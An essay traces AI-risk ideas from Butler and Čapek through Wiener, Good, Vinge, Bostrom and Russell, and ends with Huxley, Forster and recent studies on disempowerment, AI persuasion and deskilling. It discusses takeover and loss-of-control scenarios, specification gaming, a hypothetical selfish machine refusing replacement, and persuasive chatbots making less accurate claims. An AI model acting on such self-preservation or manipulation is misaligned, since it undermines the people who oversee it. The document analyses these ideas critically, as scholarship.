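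The revolt grows out of Helena's kindness. She came to the factory hoping to liberate the robots, and she persuades one of its scientists to make some of them more human. One of these, Radius, tells her, "I want to be master over others." The directors plan to make a different kind of robot for each nation, so that the robots will hate each other, but the revolt comes first. While the robots surround the building, the directors argue about whose fault it is. The business manager blames demand, saying that the whole world wanted robots and the firm only supplied them.

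In Čapek's R.U.R., the robots kill every human except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Then they find that they can't make any more robots, because Helena has burned the only copy of the formula. Butler thought that machines that needed people would treat them kindly. Čapek's robots need people just as badly but kill them anyway, then beg the last one for help. Being needed protects people only if the machines consider that need before they act.

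In the last scene, two robots have fallen in love and each offers to die for the other. Alquist sends them out into the world as a new Adam and Eve. The scene is moving on stage but useless as a forecast, because nothing in how the robots are made explains their love.

### Čapek's comments on the play

When the play reached London in 1923, people disagreed about what it meant. The English version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), is subtitled "A Fantastic Melodrama". The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) agreed with that description and warned that the satirical touches could make one "mistake it for a play of ideas". In June the theatre held a public debate with G. K. Chesterton, Bernard Shaw and Commander Kenworthy. According to The Spectator (1923), Chesterton took it for granted that the play was about capitalism, while Kenworthy found lessons in it about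 the madness of war. Čapek thought the critics were paying too much attention to one of his devices, and replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's *RUR*).

By 1935 Karel Čapek was less patient. He had read that a film made in Moscow showed mechanical robots trampling the world, and he responded in a newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He wrote that his robots were made by chemistry and had no cogwheels. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in them. Anyone who believed this, he wrote, either overvalued machinery unforgivably or insulted life. He had meant to protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times", but the world had remade his robots in metal. He admitted that it took "considerable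 inaccuracy and mysticism" for his own robots to acquire souls.

The column, written fifteen years after the play, is partly a comic performance, and Čapek denies less in it than he seems to. He rejects the idea that metal machines could come alive, but he doesn't withdraw the play's picture of a company that replaces workers because it pays, or of people who become useless as a result. So when WNYC Studios' *Robot*, a radio programme about factory machines, says that Čapek "warned us" about things that could replace our work, the play supports the claim, even if he would have disliked the example. He evidently still had something to say about cheap labour, because a year after the column he published *War with the Newts*, in which cheap labourers again rebel. This time the labourers are amphibians, and Utopiafest points out that the love story is gone.

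The commercial part of *R.U.R.* remains plausible for the same reason as Butler's pages on competition. Each customer has a good reason to buy a robot, and nobody decides to make humanity unnecessary. But the revolt also requires robots that resent having a master, and in the play people have to give them that resentment.

### How satire became prophecy

The Marginalian (2022) writes that Butler "prophesied the future of what we now call artificial intelligence". Hale (2025), in *In 1863, Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise*, credits him with "unnerving accuracy" and reports that the letter was circulating again after Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared it on X. Hale explains that Butler expected the machines to be kind, but doesn't mention that Butler later called the theory absurd. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* presents Butler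 as a forerunner of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It says that Butler foresaw "hostile creatures", but the full text of the letter, further down the same page, has "glorious creatures".

The same thing has happened to Čapek. The summary above Bolton's *Prove You're Not a Robot* (2024) praises his play's "uncannily prescient vision of artificial life". World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) places the play in a line of cautionary tales that leads to *The Terminator*. The European Parliament has also named Čapek in a resolution on robots.

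Selective quotation partly explains this. The passages Hale calls the "most prophetic" don't include the amorous steam engines, and without them the letter sounds solemn. *The Press* made a similar cut when it reprinted *Darwin Among the Machines* in December 1935, six months after Čapek's column, leaving out the passage about the machines' perfect morals. The larger cause is that machines have changed. Readers in 1863 could see the joke because they knew what steam engines were like, but someone who has just been talking to a chatbot may miss it.

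Hindsight also makes Butler look more far-sighted than he was. He was not alone in writing about self-reproducing machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea, counts at least three authors who wrote about it at length within about twenty years. Butler gave no date for the takeover, and the only change he describes precisely enough to check is that watches might make clocks extinct, which hasn't happened. Anyone who uses Butler in an argument about AI today should mention that he was joking, and would do better to quote his pages on dependence than his call for war.

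## How did scientists turn the stories into arguments?

Samuel Butler disowned the idea of a machine takeover, and Karel Čapek refused responsibility for it. From the 1940s, people with scientific training took up the old stories again, this time seriously. Most kept the outcome, in which people lose control of something they made, and looked for a better reason why it might happen. Several named the story they started from.

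### Asimov's three laws

Isaac Asimov, who trained as a chemist, did this inside fiction. He started from the revolt and treated it as a design fault that a competent manufacturer would prevent. In his stories the Frankenstein complex is mostly the public's problem. The manufacturer builds three safeguards into every robot's brain:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
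2. A robot must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

"Runaround" (1942) shows how Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics can fail without any robot breaking them. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are stranded on Mercury and will die of the heat unless they get selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch it from a pool, without mentioning that their lives depend on it. Hours later, Speedy is still circling the pool and hasn't brought any back.

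Powell works out that something near the pool is dangerous to robots. Because Speedy is an expensive model, his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law, and because Donovan gave his order casually, the Second Law compels him only weakly. Speedy advances until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, so he ends up circling the pool at the distance where the two are equal. Powell ends the deadlock by walking out into the deadly sunlight, so that the First Law forces Speedy to rescue him.

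If the laws worked as a strict ranking, Speedy would have marched into danger, since obedience comes before self-protection. Instead, they act in his brain as forces of different strengths, and somebody had adjusted one of the strengths for a sensible commercial reason. The First Law had no effect until he could see that a human was in danger. Unlike Frankenstein's creature, Speedy has no grievance, but his makers are still surprised by what he does. Asimov's story thus makes an engineering argument that safeguards can rule out a revolt and still fail, because rules that are reasonable individually can interfere with each other. He invented both the robot and its fault, so the story isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it does counter the view that a short list of rules is enough.

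Some people seem to have missed that. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot*, Asimov recalls that people working in artificial intelligence sometimes told him the laws would serve as a good guide. He admits that when he began writing about robots, he was certain none would exist in his lifetime.

### Turing's use of *Erewhon*

Alan Turing openly took his story from Butler. Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, that a machine could learn from experience. He reasoned that because such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

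Turing kept the conclusion of Butler's "Book of the Machines" and dropped nearly everything that led up to it, including the comparison with evolution and the call to destroy the machines. He replaced self-regulating engines, the weakest part of Butler's case, with machines that learn. Turing explains why the machines would become cleverer than us but, like Butler, hardly explains why they would end up in charge.

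In another talk that year, quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing supposed that we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even then, he said, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. This worry is separate from losing control, because even if an off-switch protected people from a cleverer machine, they would still have to accept being less intelligent than it.

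### Wiener's slow supervisors

The mathematician Norbert Wiener supplied much of what Turing left out. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) also began with Butler. Wiener complained that people had dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and so its owners can step in at any time.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each legal move by adding up several factors its programmer had chosen, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with its own weight. Between games it reviewed the record of earlier play and looked for the weights that were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

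From this Wiener built an argument about speed:

- A machine that learns can arrive at strategies its designers didn't foresee.
- People may be able to understand any such strategy eventually, but the machine may have finished by then.
- They may therefore not know that they ought to stop it until it is too late, even if they have a switch that works.
- If they can't correct the machine along the way, they have to give it the right purpose at the start.

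The third point is the original one. Wiener compares the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who can't stand up because he gets no information about his body's position.

Wiener then turned to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water, can't stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener kept two elements of the story, an order that is carried out too well and the lack of a command to stop. He added that if the boy had had to look up the spell to stop the broom in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

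Wiener took the example of a badly worded wish from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A father uses a talisman to wish for £200. A man from the factory then tells him that his son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener drew the moral that magic grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for, and that machines which learn may well be just as literal. In the earlier paper, he had advised being sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

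The golem, the clay man that a rabbi of Prague supposedly brought to life, gives Wiener's book its title but plays only a small part in its argument. Wiener calls the machine the golem's modern counterpart, mainly so that he can discuss creation by God, by people and by machines together. *R.U.R.* matters more to the argument, though Wiener skips the robots' revolt and uses the play to describe a kind of boss who wants efficient subordinates who never talk back. He thought such people also like machines because they can blame them for a terrible decision. The book reached a fair number of readers for a work of this kind, and according to The Marginalian's *Moral Wisdom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, it won a National Book Award after his death.

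Wiener's remedies are more practical than his reputation suggests. He wanted people to stay involved, with an expert checking a machine's translations and a doctor completing its diagnoses. He would have hated to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He accepted devices that make a machine fail harmlessly, but pointed out that these protect only against dangers somebody has already recognised. A handle helps only if the passenger has time to grab it, and he doesn't reconcile this with his main argument, which is about machines that don't leave people that time.

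Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article Wiener drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the paper never printed. The article already used the genie in the bottle to argue that machines will do what we ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Ten years later, he could add the checkers program as a working example and explain why the mistake might be impossible to correct in time.

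### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program Wiener had cited, rejected the argument in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's paper. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

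Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on an earlier paper and quotes with agreement Wiener's 1952 view that the danger lay not in any "independent will" but in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" built into a machine.

The claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in is true in the way that a theorem contains nothing beyond its axioms, yet mathematicians still find theorems surprising. Samuel had put everything into his checkers program that it needed to beat him, and presumably he didn't foresee the winning moves. His remark about subsidiary intentions is a bigger concession. By his account, a programmer who asks for victory has also asked for whatever follows from it under the rules, whether or not he thought of it, which is very nearly what worried Wiener.

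Samuel's account also fits present systems less well than it fitted his own. A programmer in 1960 could at least list the factors a program considered. A chatbot's developers write a training procedure and choose the training text, but nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows.

Samuel had a better case against Wiener's language. Wiener said that checkers programs "most definitely escape" from their makers' complete control, which is an overstatement about programs that can only choose moves on a board. He also wrote about clever slaves who dominate their masters, and a reader could easily take this for the kind of revolt that Samuel was denying. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1981 he was describing Wiener's worry as "almost paranoid" and his fears as largely unjustified, given how much good computers had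 done, though in a draft of the same comments he guessed that recent progress would have made Wiener worry more. Samuel's judgment was reasonable for the computers of 1981. But Wiener's warning applied only to fast learning machines in charge of actions that nobody can undo, so twenty years of good results from systems like payroll software don't test it.

### The misread command in numbers

Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from a war game, and if the rules for winning left out something that mattered to the country, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country.

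Suppose, for example, that the game awards 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and none for anything else. The people who ordered the machine also care about their own cities, and for them losing one is as bad as losing 50 points. The machine has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Enemy bases destroyed | Own cities lost | Game score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
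| Limited strike | 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| All-out strike | 9 | 6 | 90 | −210 |

The machine compares the game scores of 0, 40 and 90 and picks the all-out strike, which is by far the worst plan for its owners. It does so because the cities appear nowhere in the score, not because it hates its owners or wants to be free of them. If the programmers replace the game score with the figures in the last column, a machine with the same abilities picks the limited strike. Engineers call this kind of mistake a specification error, because the fault lies in what someone told the machine to maximise. The game score is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what people really want because it is easier to count.

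A less capable machine might never have thought of the all-out strike. It would have settled on the limited one, which would have done less damage and pleased its owners. The proxy looks fine until the machine is capable enough to find a plan that scores well without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Mentioning the cities isn't enough either. Suppose the programmers notice the omission and subtract 8 points for each city lost. The all-out strike then scores 42, and the machine still chooses it. At 9 points a city, it scores 36, and the machine chooses the limited strike. The programmers have to get the weight roughly right, and do the same for everything else a plan might destroy, including things they haven't thought of.

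The numbers also show that the tales mislead by including malice, which a machine doesn't need in order to do harm. There are plenty of harmless ways to get £200, and a merely literal talisman would have no reason to pick the one that kills the son. Jacobs's paw picks it because a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate. The genie in the *Arabian Nights*, whom Wiener also counts as literal-minded, has openly sworn to kill whoever frees him. A machine with a bad specification does harm when the harmful plan scores higher, as it does here, or when pursuing the goal causes harm that the score doesn't penalize.

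### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War, examined the idea of machines that improve machines. Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. People who quote him as a prophet of doom tend to leave that sentence out.

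1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

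This argument falls short of the "simple and elegant proof" that Gizmodo calls it. The first three steps are close to true by definition, but the fourth depends on how much better each machine is than the one before. If every machine designs a successor 20 per cent more capable than itself, capability doubles in about four generations and passes ten times the original in thirteen. If the gains instead halve each time, from 20 per cent of the original capability to 10, then 5 and so on, the total improvement never reaches 40 per cent. Good's premises don't determine which case is real or how long a generation takes. A design that needs a new factory could take years.

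A second difficulty with the condition about docility is that Good hopes the machine will tell us how to control it, but we would already need a good deal of control over it to trust the answer. Good (1959) had been more careful in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This requires more than docility, because the machine in the war game is perfectly docile but lacks the right aim.

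Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point about control outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one, but he didn't name it, so we don't know who wrote it. Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one. The story gave him an objection to his own argument, because the chain of improvement might stop at the first machine. The objection isn't strong, since a selfish machine could still improve itself.

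Others in computing were reading the same kind of fiction. The mathematician Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey for the magazine *Computers and Automation*, valued such stories less for their forecasts than for their concern with the social and moral side of new technology. Journalists used them more loosely. Burck (1964) opens *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as two examples of one ancient fear. Wiener had used the apprentice to distinguish a bad order from a rebellion, but Burck's opening groups the two together.

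### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Vernor Vinge was a successful science-fiction novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science at a university. In his essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. No machine had surpassed people in every intellectual field when the thirty years ended in 2023, but he had also given 2030 as an outer limit.

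Vinge started from a problem that novelists face. Readers have to be able to follow a story about the future, but he couldn't write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than himself. From this, he argued that our present ways of predicting the future would stop working once such minds were making the important decisions. He called that point the *singularity* and compared it to a black hole, from which very little information escapes. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier for runaway technological change.

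The difficulty is real, but it isn't evidence of whether or when the event will come. Vinge based his forecast on faster computers and on Good's passage about the explosion, which he quotes. He thought Good had stopped too early, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also answered Asimov by arguing that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. *Erewhon* makes the same point about anyone who keeps inferior machines, but the resemblance doesn't show influence, since Vinge could easily have worked it out for himself.

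### Fables since Bostrom

The best-known recent writers on the subject still use fables, often ones they invented. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, opens *Superintelligence* (2014) with some sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper. One of them suggests learning how to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished. He keeps the powerful helper that may turn dangerous from the stories of revolt, but uses it to ask whether people should solve the problem of control before they make such a helper. The fable poses that question well. It can't show that the danger is real, because owls are known to prey on small birds, while people still dispute whether AI resembles an owl.

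In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the misread command the King Midas problem. He quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine, and took at least part of the argument from him. Russell drops the story's lesson about greed. His point applies to sensible wishes as well as foolish ones like Midas's, since nobody can list everything they want left alone. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to let themselves be switched off.

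Eliezer Yudkowsky is the hardest of the three to classify, because he rejects one kind of story but writes another. The Singularity Institute, the research group he co-founded, dismissed the "robot rebellion" of resentful machines as science fiction and said it was interested in analysis, "not storytelling". It thought the more likely danger was indifference, since humans need scarce resources to survive and an AI system could use those resources for something else. Yet Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) tells a story about a machine that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and an explosion throws her body out.

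This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Yudkowsky's story is a counterexample to the idea that we can simply tell a powerful machine what we want. A counterexample only has to be coherent, and anyone can check that the wish as worded doesn't mention keeping the mother alive. But forecasting a robot rebellion requires evidence that robots would come to resent us, which a story can't provide.

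It is much less clear how far this generation learned from the earlier one. Pessimists Archive has "no doubt" that Wiener influenced today's warnings. That is easy to show for Russell, but the evidence is thinner for the people around Yudkowsky. A contributor to Less Wrong, the forum where many of them wrote, posted passages from the 1960 paper under the title *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* and was struck by how strongly they overlapped with the forum's themes. If its members had generally learned the argument from Wiener, the overlap would hardly have been surprising. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted on the same forum, includes Turing's 1951 talk. But Yudkowsky had by then been publishing on the subject for more than a decade, so the timeline is better evidence of who had the ideas first than of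 where he found them.

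## What did Huxley warn about, if not thinking machines?

Articles about AI regularly mention Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), but the novel has no artificial mind in it. While Wiener, Good and Vinge worried about what a clever machine might do, Huxley worried about what people in power might do to everyone else, and that most people might hardly object.

*Brave New World* takes place in the seventh century after Henry Ford, in a World State that has abolished war and the family and rarely needs to punish anyone. Its hatcheries grow babies in bottles, stunt future labourers with alcohol while they are still embryos, and can produce ninety-six identical twins from one egg. Recorded voices teach the children in their sleep to like their caste. Adults have sport, casual sex, films they can feel as well as see, and soma, a drug that cheers them up without a hangover.

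In chapter 16 of *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, explains the system to three men who have caused trouble. He says it would be simple to cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours, but when the state tried this across all of Ireland, the only results were unrest and a large rise in the consumption of soma. The Inventions Office has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes, which Mond chooses not to use. Factories could make all the food, but he keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer.

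Mond therefore holds machines back so that people have enough to do, the reverse of what Butler and Čapek described. He would presumably have shelved a chatbot along with the other inventions. An AI system that eliminated routine work would wreck his society, which relies on light, simple jobs to fill its labourers' day.

The Controller's excuse is that more leisure would be cruel to the workers. Huxley had worried about leisure since the 1920s. In *Aldous Huxley* (1990), the literary scholar Christoph Bode quotes a 1924 essay in which Huxley predicts that shorter hours would increase the demand for "time-killers and substitutes for thought", among which he included fiction. Huxley also argued that big companies would supply the amusement, and that it would pay them to aim low, because they make the most money by selling the fewest different products to the most customers. In these early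 essays, there is no Controller, and companies sell distraction because people buy it. That is much closer to the business of a present-day technology firm than anything in the novel.

Like Butler's idea of a machine takeover, *Brave New World* began as a joke. Huxley (1963), in an address given to the American Academy of Arts and Letters the previous May, said the novel started as a parody of *Men Like Gods*, a cheerful utopia by H. G. Wells. Unlike Butler, who disowned his idea, Huxley came to take his more seriously.

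### The argument of 1958

In 1931 Huxley thought that nothing like the World State would arrive in his grandchildren's lifetime. In his essay collection *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) places it "just around the next corner". He gives two main reasons why power was becoming more concentrated.

The first is over-population. When a population outgrows its resources, people become poor and restless, the central government takes on more powers to keep order, and those who hold these powers come to enjoy them. The second is what he calls over-organisation. As the machinery of mass production improves, it becomes more complicated and expensive, until only large firms can afford it. Small firms go under, as do small newspapers that can't afford paper, presses and syndicated news, leaving only Big Business and Big Government.

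This gives rulers power but doesn't make anyone content to obey them. Huxley turns to psychology to explain what could. He argues that punishment stops unwanted behaviour only for a time and that rewarding wanted behaviour works better in the long run, so a ruler who can please people has less need to frighten them. The methods he covers are propaganda, advertising, brainwashing, drugs, subliminal messages and lessons during sleep. For a dictator who wants people to take the drugs, Huxley thinks it will probably be "enough merely to make the pills available". American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions for tranquillisers a year.

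In the society Huxley foresees, the constitution, elections, parliaments and supreme courts all remain, but a small group and its experts run the country as they like. He compares the citizens to the dodo, which gave up flying because it could easily feed itself on the ground. He expects them to demand their freedom back if their rations fall, and to give it up again when times improve.

Parts of the book have aged badly. Huxley thought it "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years every over-populated poor country would be under totalitarian rule, but in 1977 Indian voters threw out a government that had suspended their civil liberties. In one chapter he worried that medicine was lowering average intelligence by keeping alive people he considered unfit. He also expected subliminal messages to become an everyday part of politics, although he noticed that the famous experiment behind the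 idea, which supposedly raised popcorn sales in a cinema by half, had no controls. The man who announced the experiment later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything.

Huxley's pages on over-organisation have held up much better. He argued that expensive machinery favours those who can afford it, and few machines have ever cost as much as the data centres that train the largest AI models.

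Huxley's views were also less settled than people who call him a prophet tend to suggest. In an earlier essay with the same title, written about twenty-five years after the novel, he expected the near future to be closer to George Orwell's *1984*, because he thought rival dictatorships short of food would find it easier to hit their subjects than to please them. He reversed this forecast within about two years. He also wrote in that essay that soma was not intrinsically evil and that a harmless drug of that kind might be a great blessing, but he complained that rulers might use it to make people love their servitude.

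The claim about captive minds is harder to judge than any of the forecasts. According to the 1958 book, a person under this sort of control believes he is acting freely, and "that he is not free is apparent only to other people". If so, his saying that he is happy is not evidence that he is free, and an observer can claim to see servitude anywhere. Butler's call for war on the machines relied on the same flawed reasoning. A fairer test is what happens when somebody wants to leave. In Brave New World, Mond sends two of his three visitors to islands and refuses to let the third go with them, which is better evidence of tyranny than the use of soma.

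### What he said about technology

Huxley's late talks and interviews are mostly about control of the mind. On American television on 18 May 1958 (Blank on Blank, *Interview by Mike Wallace*), he said that "impersonal forces" were reducing freedom and that there were technological devices anybody could use to speed this up (Open Culture, *Aldous Huxley Tells Mike Wallace What Will Destroy Democracy*). He also called all technology "in itself morally neutral", giving the example of atomic energy, which could blow people up or replace coal and oil (Mental Floss, *Watch Aldous Huxley Discuss 'Technodictators'*, 2016). In *The Ultimate Revolution*, a talk at Berkeley in March 1962, he described techniques by which a ruling group could get its subjects to consent to their own servitude. He mentioned a recent conference in Santa Barbara on technology and society only to say that it hadn't dealt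 directly with control of the mind.

Writers who apply Huxley to current technology prefer a remark from a 1961 interview. Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley Explains How Man Became "the Victim of His Own Technology"* (2024) takes its title from that remark and opens with an Apple advertisement in which a hydraulic press crushes musical instruments and art supplies into a tablet. In The Spectator's *Our brave new world* (December 2025), the anthropologist Max Horder uses Huxley to argue against people who say generative AI is "just a tool". He equates soma with TikTok and thinks Huxley would be horrified by AI's power to erode critical thinking, though he offers no evidence that AI has this effect.

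"Morally neutral" is very close to what people mean by "just a tool", so Huxley neither fully supports nor fully opposes Horder. He thought that people could put almost any device to good or bad use, but also that expensive machinery tends to concentrate power even if nobody intends it to. The second view is more useful for thinking about AI, but he didn't apply it to computers in 1958. The automata in *Brave New World Revisited* are people, and the book doesn't discuss computers, although Turing and Wiener had been warning about thinking machines for years.

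Huxley reportedly wrote an introduction to a 1934 edition of Butler's *Erewhon*, so he very probably knew its "Book of the Machines" and the easily contented public described there. The citizens in his own fiction are much the same, but he names Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who takes away people's freedom and feeds them, as the source for them. This is not enough evidence to credit Huxley with a view about whether machines could think or take control.

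### Forster's machine

Unlike *Brave New World*, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about a machine. Forster later said the story was a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's utopias, so he and Huxley were both responding to Wells's optimism.

People in the story live underground, each alone in a six-sided room with buttons for food, music, hot baths and a bed. They see each other on glowing plates and give one another ten-minute lectures, preferably on ideas several steps removed from direct observation. Vashti, who lectures on music, has a son, Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world and begs her to visit him in person. When she finally does, he tells her he trained his weak muscles by walking up and down outside his room, then climbed a shaft to the surface, where the Machine's repair apparatus dragged him back.

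Years later the music develops odd gasping noises, the fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. People complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. Nobody can repair the Machine, because each technician knows only his own part of it and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The beds stop coming, then the light and air fail, and everyone underground dies, leaving a few people alive on the surface.

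Forster doesn't say whether the Machine thinks, but it makes little difference, because the people die from no longer being able to look after themselves. They can't repair anything, can hardly walk, and dislike being touched. The World State in *Brave New World* works perfectly and would be a bad place even if it lasted for ever, while Forster's society becomes deadly when the equipment fails. The two warnings therefore need different evidence. Forster's is easier to test, because an experimenter can take a machine away and measure how well people manage. Testing Huxley's requires deciding what freedom is worth to a person who doesn't miss it.

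### From television to AI

The American media critic Neil Postman applied Huxley's warning to entertainment in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), which begins by contrasting Huxley with Orwell. Orwell feared people who would ban books, Postman writes, while Huxley feared that nobody would want to read one. Postman thought American television had proved Huxley right, and he quotes Huxley's complaint in *Brave New World Revisited* that earlier thinkers had overlooked "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions".

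In both of Huxley's books about the World State, rulers hand out distractions on purpose, to stop their subjects from paying attention to politics. Postman's account of Huxley leaves these rulers out. In it, no Big Brother is needed, because people come to love whatever takes away their ability to think. This version matches Huxley's 1924 essay, and it is the one people now apply to phones and chatbots. Postman said little about AI. He thought the computer was vastly overrated, but complained that Americans were accepting it as thoughtlessly as they had accepted television.

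Postman and Horder cite Huxley, but the best-known recent argument of this type only resembles his. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote and spend money, and the rest is that these institutions can't work without them. Firms need staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably loyal.

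As AI systems take over this work, that reason weakens. As in *Erewhon*, any firm or country that holds back falls behind its competitors. When people lose influence in one area, they also find it harder to keep it in another. If AI companies earn most of the money, for instance, they can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can help persuade voters to accept those laws. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the future, an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system revolts.

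Forster's Kuno says of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die", and *Gradual Disempowerment* in effect explains why he might be right. It also shares Huxley's picture of institutions that keep their old forms after power has moved elsewhere. But it differs from Huxley on whether rulers need the people they rule. Mond keeps people happy because he needs their labour and fears their anger. Rulers with machines to do the work and the policing would have neither reason, and might not even provide soma.

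The weakest part of the argument is the step from people not being needed to people losing their power. Pensioners in rich democracies do very little paid work, yet governments have treated them well because they vote and own property. Kulveit and his co-authors can reply that pensioners live in societies that still need nearly everyone else. That is a fair answer, but nobody has seen a society that doesn't need most of its people, so the evidence can't settle the question yet.

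### Persuasion, comfort and lost skill

Huxley's claim that persuasion can replace force is partly testable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who hadn't had such a conversation. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. The researchers surveyed some participants again a month later and found that more than a third of the effect remained.

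Huxley would have recognised the danger in this, since whoever trains the model can choose which views it promotes. The method would probably have surprised him, because he expected manipulators to bypass people's reason with jingles, drugs and hidden images. The chatbots used arguments, and they were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. The changes that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The result resembled what Huxley called rational propaganda, which appeals to evidence, but the evidence was often wrong.

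The experiments show that a chatbot can shift people's opinions, but not that it can make them docile. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, whereas most people outside an experiment can close the chat. Rival parties can also use the same models. And persuading people is different from making them content, since someone whom a chatbot has talked into opposing a new tax is more trouble for the government than before.

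Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are a better match for soma. In several studies by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, published in 2025, is less encouraging. They gave 981 people a chatbot and randomly varied whether it used text or voice and what kind of conversation it was for. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they spent less time with other people. But the trial can't show that the chatbot made them lonely, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may have talked more.

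Another 2025 study, from four Polish medical centres, found a result closer to what Forster's story would lead one to expect. Doctors there had begun using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 examinations done without AI, some from the three months before it was introduced and some from the three months after. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop.

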